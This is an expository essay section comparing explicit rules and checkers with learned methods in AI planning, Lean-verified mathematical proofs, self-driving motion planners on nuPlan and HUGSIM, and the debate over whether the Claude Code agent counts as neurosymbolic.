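In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam (2024) describes progress on PlanBench, a planning test his group developed in 2022, as surprisingly slow. Its 600 standard block problems have only three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them, and none solved even 5% of the disguised version. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They also gave it harder tasks, with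 and without a checker that could send answers back up to ten times.

| Task | Problems | Solved alone | Solved with checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, at least 20 steps | 110 | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 55 | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Colouring a network | 50 | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 180 | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
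| Trips through ten cities | 200 | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

Part of the gain must come from having more attempts, and Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't tell how the model used the feedback. The checker also changed how the system failed. Alone, o1-preview gave a wrong answer or none to most of the Sokoban problems. With the checker, the system still left more than half unsolved, but it presented no faulty plan as a solution.

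The claim that language models can't plan is now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new tasks in eight domains, far harder than PlanBench's. Some block problems had hundreds of blocks. The language models had no tools, and the three conventional planners they were compared with had half an hour per task. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

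| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles from its training. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in those domains with random names than with normal ones. Companies have since released stronger models.

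These results remove one reason for using a symbolic planner, but there is still reason to use a checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks with normal names, and Corrêa and colleagues identified the failures by running every plan through VAL. A user without VAL would have to find the bad plans some other way. Conventional planners also use much less computation, typically solving tasks within seconds on a single processor core. For both planners and checkers, as with the household planner, someone still has to describe the actions correctly.

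### Proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks every step against the rules of logic, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. Marra and colleagues name language models that work with Lean, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, as prominent hybrids of neural and symbolic methods.

AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. It learned partly by practising on formal problems, using Lean to confirm which attempts had succeeded. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, so this result provides little evidence about whether a machine can formalize a question correctly.

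A year later, an OpenAI model did better without a proof checker. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), it solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, with no tools, and scored 35 out of 42 points. The model evidently didn't need a checker to find correct proofs, but experts had to confirm that they were correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former medallists graded them independently.

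Solutions to research problems are harder for experts to check by reading. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten problems from a challenge called First Proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company reports that it first thought its solution to the second problem was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

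On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalized, and that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. This check is a large practical gain when there are hundreds of papers and few people qualified to read each one.

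A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used them to formalize "revenue minus costs is never below zero" could correctly prove the statement even for a company that loses money. A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though not necessarily the proof, which may be far longer.

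Lean can't show that a result is new or important either. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August 2026, all with Lean versions, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof also doesn't show how the model found it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI claims that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Although anyone can recheck a Lean proof, only OpenAI can rerun the experiment, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

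### Which problems will it solve?

A checker can assess an answer only after the model produces it, so it makes accepted answers more dependable but doesn't help users predict which questions will get one. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. If each family of results came from one problem, OpenAI published solutions or progress for about one in eleven. For the ten results in August, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison (2026) pointed out. Ten proofs would pass Lean's checks whether the model had attempted ten problems or a thousand, but those two success rates would lead to very different expectations about the next problem.

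Past results can help a little in predicting which tasks a system will solve. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests with normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about tightening nuts with spanners that break after one use, but only 16 of 45 about planning the work of planetary rovers. A user could rely on it for the first kind and use another tool for the second. Conventional planners' results also vary by domain. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 tasks in a lift-control domain and 21 of 45 in one about painting floor tiles. Its explicit rules make its plans correct, but a user can't tell from them at a glance whether it will find a plan before time runs out.

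Impossible problems are particularly difficult to handle. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible block-stacking problems. The model recognised 27 as impossible but produced complete plans for 54. A checker would reject all 54 plans, but each rejection would show only that a particular plan fails. Even after many rejections, the user wouldn't know whether the problem is impossible or the model needs another try.

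## Does better learning make explicit rules unnecessary?

Language models can now match conventional planners without tools, and they have found correct proofs without a proof checker. Results like these are relevant to an old argument that explicit rules are useful only until learning improves.

The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so adding their own knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later a general method overtakes their program.

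Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a program beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through a massive number of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, helped by programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks replaced programs that looked for edges, as Shakey's did. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but thinks it eventually stops helping and even hinders further progress.

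Sutton's essay criticizes built-in human knowledge rather than symbols, as its chess example shows. Deep Blue was a symbolic system that applied the explicit rules of chess to explicit positions, with little learning. Sutton counts it as a success because its strength came from search and not from human advice about good moves. In 2025 he linked symbols more closely to built-in knowledge, saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", as quoted in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* The same article notes that Stockfish, today's best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves.

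People on both sides of this dispute often confuse three claims: that rules make a system more capable, that rules make it more reliable, and that people have to write the rules by hand. Sutton's examples are strong evidence about capability and hand-written knowledge, but almost no evidence about reliability in the sense that matters here, because he measures progress by results such as games won rather than by whether anyone could foresee the failures.

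### LeCun, Marcus and Garcez

LeCun's objection is technical. According to Scientific American, he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. His 2022 remarks suggest he meant that modules must be differentiable, a requirement that abductive learning and similar methods avoid. The objection also applies only to rules used in training, since a program that checks a finished plan doesn't need gradients.

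Marcus has defended symbols for more than two decades. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued that symbol manipulation provides structures that neural networks mostly lacked, such as a database-style record for each individual, which lets a program change a person's address without changing their name or date of birth. He noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, had compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once wrongly thought carried light. Marcus replied that most researchers avoided symbols for sociological rather than logical reasons.

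Belle and Marcus make one argument about capability and another about guarantees. The first is that a separate solver is unavoidable, because replacing one name with another changes nothing in logic but often causes language models to make mistakes. Newer results have weakened this argument, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many planning tasks with random names as with normal ones. The argument about guarantees, that a network may give some probability to outputs that violate a constraint, has held up better. More training can make violations rarer, but a network that breaks a rule once in a million cases still isn't guaranteed to follow it. Belle and Marcus call the neurosymbolic approach probably necessary but "not sufficient on its own".

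Artur d'Avila Garcez, one of the developers of Logic Tensor Networks, argues that people don't have to write the rules. In *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI* (2025), he proposes a cycle in which a program extracts rules from a partly trained network, reasons with them, and puts the results back into the network before more training. For example, a network might learn from pictures of towers that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. A program that has extracted this as a general rule can apply it to towers of any height, or to numbers. Learning can revise a rule if data contradict it.

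This is closer to Sutton's position than the tone of the debate suggests, because Sutton wants systems that can discover things for themselves instead of containing what people have discovered. But Garcez admits that extraction is the main bottleneck, and describes extracting knowledge from a large language model as daunting, "if not impossible". He also argues that symbolic rules stop errors from building up over a long chain of reasoning. That is true of errors in applying the rules, but if the extracted rules have exceptions, a longer chain is more likely to reach one.

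Symbols can reduce the need for data. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, told Scientific American about a system that answers questions such as whether the rubber object in a picture is behind the green one. A plain network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. With a symbolic program doing the reasoning, the system needed only a tenth as many, and with a hundredth it still reached 92%. Sutton would presumably expect this advantage to shrink as data and computing become cheaper. Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbols.

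### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

Driving is a good test because researchers can score rule-based and learned planners on the same job and the same roads. nuPlan combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. In its closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds and gets a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe distance. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

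Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tried the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following other cars that was already more than 20 years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4 and the car is at half its target speed. If the gap is twice the safety margin, the car accelerates at 1 − 0.0625 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the acceleration is −0.06 m/s², so the car slows down gently.

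IDM scored 76 with recorded traffic and 77 with reactive traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison, PlanCNN, scored 73 and 72. Dauner and colleagues then extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed, which works as follows:

1. It finds a route and the centre line of the lanes along it.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction.
3. It uses IDM to make 15 plans, from five target speeds and three positions in the lane.
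4. It simulates four seconds of each plan and scores the result.
5. It chooses the plan with the best score, but makes an emergency stop if even this one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92. A version with a learned part won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, though the learned part improved only the long-range forecasts of the car's path and did not change how the car drove.

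The learned planners imitated recorded drivers, and they were better than the rules at predicting where a human driver would go. They failed when they controlled the car, because a small error puts the car somewhere slightly different from the recordings, where the next error tends to be larger. In one example, the car eventually left the road.

The test also suited the rules. The simulator gave every planner the exact positions of other vehicles and a detailed map, so perception errors played no part. PDM-Closed scored its plans with a function that closely resembled nuPlan's own, and it never had to change lanes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reactive vehicles follow a similar version of IDM, which may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced these vehicles with learned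 ones that behaved much more like recorded drivers, and they report that the new traffic shows the strengths of learned planners more clearly.

### What learned planners have scored since

The table combines results from Dauner and colleagues with later results for the same nuPlan scenarios, collected in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

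| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best planner on this test | rules | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned by reinforcement | not given | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive\* | learned, with rules added | 94.8 | 93.0 |
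| Mosaic | learned and rule-based planners together | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Learning has closed most of the gap, as Sutton would have predicted. GIGAFLOW beats PDM-Closed with reactive traffic, but its developers haven't released the model, so others can't easily check the result. The two planners trained by reinforcement do particularly well in those conditions, probably because they practised driving and had to deal with their own mistakes. Mosaic, which includes a rule-based planner, has the highest score in both columns, but it leads GIGAFLOW by only 0.4 points with reactive traffic. *MDG* (2025), which describes another learned planner, reports scores only slightly below those of PDM-Closed and marks PDM-Closed as using prior knowledge of the scoring.

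On interPlan, a test of unusual and highly interactive traffic situations, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 41.2, ahead of the learned planners FlowDrive (37.0) and Diffusion Planner (24.7). This result runs against the common assumption that rules suit ordinary traffic and learning copes better with the unusual. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes a planner designed on that assumption, with rules for regular scenes and a network for rare ones. None of the three interPlan scores is good, and both the rules and the networks performed worse than in ordinary traffic.

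Even a rule-based planner depends heavily on its information about other road users. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that the planner PDM-Closed's score on the standard test fell from 92.8 to 41.1 without any predictions of their movements, and rose only to 93.8 with perfect predictions. When Dauner and colleagues removed the predictions, the score fell by only six points, so the two groups probably removed different things.

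### Textbook planners with a network's eyes

A real car has no exact list of the vehicles around it. *Look* therefore tested rule-based planners on the output of UniAD, a 2023 network that turns camera images into a driving plan. UniAD also reports the vehicles it has detected, their likely movements and the drivable area. *Look* replaced only the part of UniAD that chooses the plan.

He built 16 planners by combining four ways to choose a path with four ways to choose the movement along it. He then ran them in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars. Its 436 scenarios include cars that stand in the way, approach head-on or steer straight at the test car.

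UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100, and nine of the 16 textbook planners did better. The best, which found a path the car could physically follow and then optimised the steering and speed, scored 41.8. When a stationary car was in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. Against cars that steered at it, the textbook planner had no advantage. In one case, UniAD's planner escaped by accelerating, while the slower textbook planner was hit.

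Look's results show that a more reliable planner isn't always a more capable one. All 16 textbook planners had fewer collisions per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route, because the others drove more slowly. Rules could therefore make a car both safer and less useful.

Better planning could prevent only some of the crashes. Of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route in 31, or 17%. The learned planner clearly caused these 31 crashes, because the perception was good enough for another planner to avoid them. The rest might have been due to poor perception or to situations that none of these planners could handle.

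UniAD is also no longer a strong baseline. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the textbook planners. Look's experiment therefore shows that explicit planning can still improve a particular network's driving, but it doesn't show that explicit planning outperforms the best learned models.

The rules were readable, but their results weren't easy to predict. The planner that did best in HUGSIM was mediocre on nuPlan, scoring 81.6 in recorded traffic, while the best one on nuPlan scored only about three points more than UniAD in HUGSIM. One group of planners did badly because they barely accelerated from their starting speed. Look had set their numerical weights by an automatic random search on a different set of recordings, then reused them unchanged. Even these rule-based planners, then, weren't written entirely by hand.

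### Adding explicit checks to learned planners

Researchers now often use a rule to accept or reject a plan generated by a network, much as the following-distance rule can override a learned driver. For example, Le Large and colleagues built Mosaic, which takes one plan from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive\*. It rejects a plan if it predicts that the car would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other vehicles keep the same speed and direction. It then scores the remaining plans and follows the better one. If it rejects both, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

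Each planner on its own caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 test scenarios, while Mosaic caused 16. Both planners already had a collision check, but it worked only at low speed and braked half as hard as Mosaic's. The improvement therefore came from making an existing rule stricter. The remaining 16 collisions show that the stricter check isn't a guarantee. Its assumptions can fail, for example when a car suddenly turns or brakes.

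An engineer can find some weaknesses by reading the scoring formula:

total = collision × road × direction × progress × performance

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so a zero for any of the first three should exclude a plan, however comfortable or quick it is. But the collision factor measures how much the vehicles overlap, and it never falls below 0.5 for a stationary obstacle, so only the two-second check, not the score, excludes a plan that hits one. A reader can find this gap in the scoring rule, but nobody could find one like it by reading FlowDrive's weights.

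Mosaic records which planner it chose and why it rejected the other, so its decisions are traceable. Predicting them is harder because the system can switch planners at every step. Even someone who knew PDM-Closed very well would need to know when the network's plan would score higher.

Rules can also help train a network. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes how rule-based planners can provide training examples for a vision-language-action model. The researchers kept a simulated run only if the car finished it without colliding or leaving the road. They also compared several planners and found that PDM-Closed was usually best at junctions and traffic lights, while others did better around stationary obstacles. Rules used only for training may improve the network's driving, but they can't block a dangerous plan when the car is on the road.

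In driving, then, better learning has weakened the case for using rules to supply driving skill more than the case for using them as a check. People also have to write far less knowledge into a check. Mosaic's collision test is a few lines of geometry, whereas a complete set of driving rules would have to cover situations such as a police officer waving the car through a red light.

### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

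The same dispute has reached coding agents. In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked, Marcus claimed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent proved him right. His main evidence was a file called print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" consisting largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points (places where the program chooses between paths) and 12 levels of nesting. In his view, Anthropic had turned to classical symbolic AI because it found language models too erratic for work that has to be exact. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

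Programmers who commented on the essay replied that this was ordinary software around a model. Almost every program contains if-then conditions. One commenter pointed out that, by this standard, ChatGPT would have been neurosymbolic from the start because it checks users' passwords. Several also thought that a function of more than 3,000 lines was bad engineering. Marcus agreed that the symbolic code was "a mess".

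The definition that Mättas and colleagues use requires symbolic operations to contribute directly to the system's learning or reasoning, for instance by checking or limiting its outputs. The password check doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't affect how the model reaches an answer. A branch in print.ts that chose how to display text wouldn't meet it for the same reason, but one that blocked a command the model had proposed might. We can't tell from the number of branches how many meet the definition.

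A better reason to apply the label to Claude Code is that the model writes programs and uses the results of running them. Suppose a user asks it to repair a function that sorts dates. The model writes new code, the computer runs the tests, and one test fails. The error message goes back to the model, which tries again. This meets the definition because the model has produced something explicit, and a symbolic system has executed it and influenced the next step. Claude Code would meet the definition in this way even if print.ts were short and tidy.

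Garcez reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that an agent can become neurosymbolic when its model generates programs and the system manipulates and runs them. But he argues that a network isn't neurosymbolic just because it is written in a programming language, or because it reads and writes symbols as language models do. Belle and Marcus were more cautious in a paper published a month before Marcus's essay, leaving open whether connecting a Python interpreter, which runs programs, counts in the same way as connecting a logical solver.

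For predictability, whether a system uses a solver or an interpreter matters more than whether it is called neurosymbolic. If a correctly working solver reports that a set of statements has no solution, it has none. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, even one that deletes the wrong files. Garcez traces the safety concerns about agents to the unintended consequences of running code whose meaning nobody has formally defined. A coding agent can meet the definition of neurosymbolic AI without any useful limits on its behavior.

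Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code works well also needs evidence that a count of branches can't provide. Someone would have to run the same model with different software around it, or different models with the same software, and Marcus reports no such comparison.

Suppose a model did far better once the software around it kept more information from earlier steps available to it. The software would clearly matter, but the improvement wouldn't show that symbolic reasoning was responsible, because the software would contain no new logical rules about the task. Nor would the improvement count against Sutton, because keeping useful information available is a general technique, not knowledge about a particular task.
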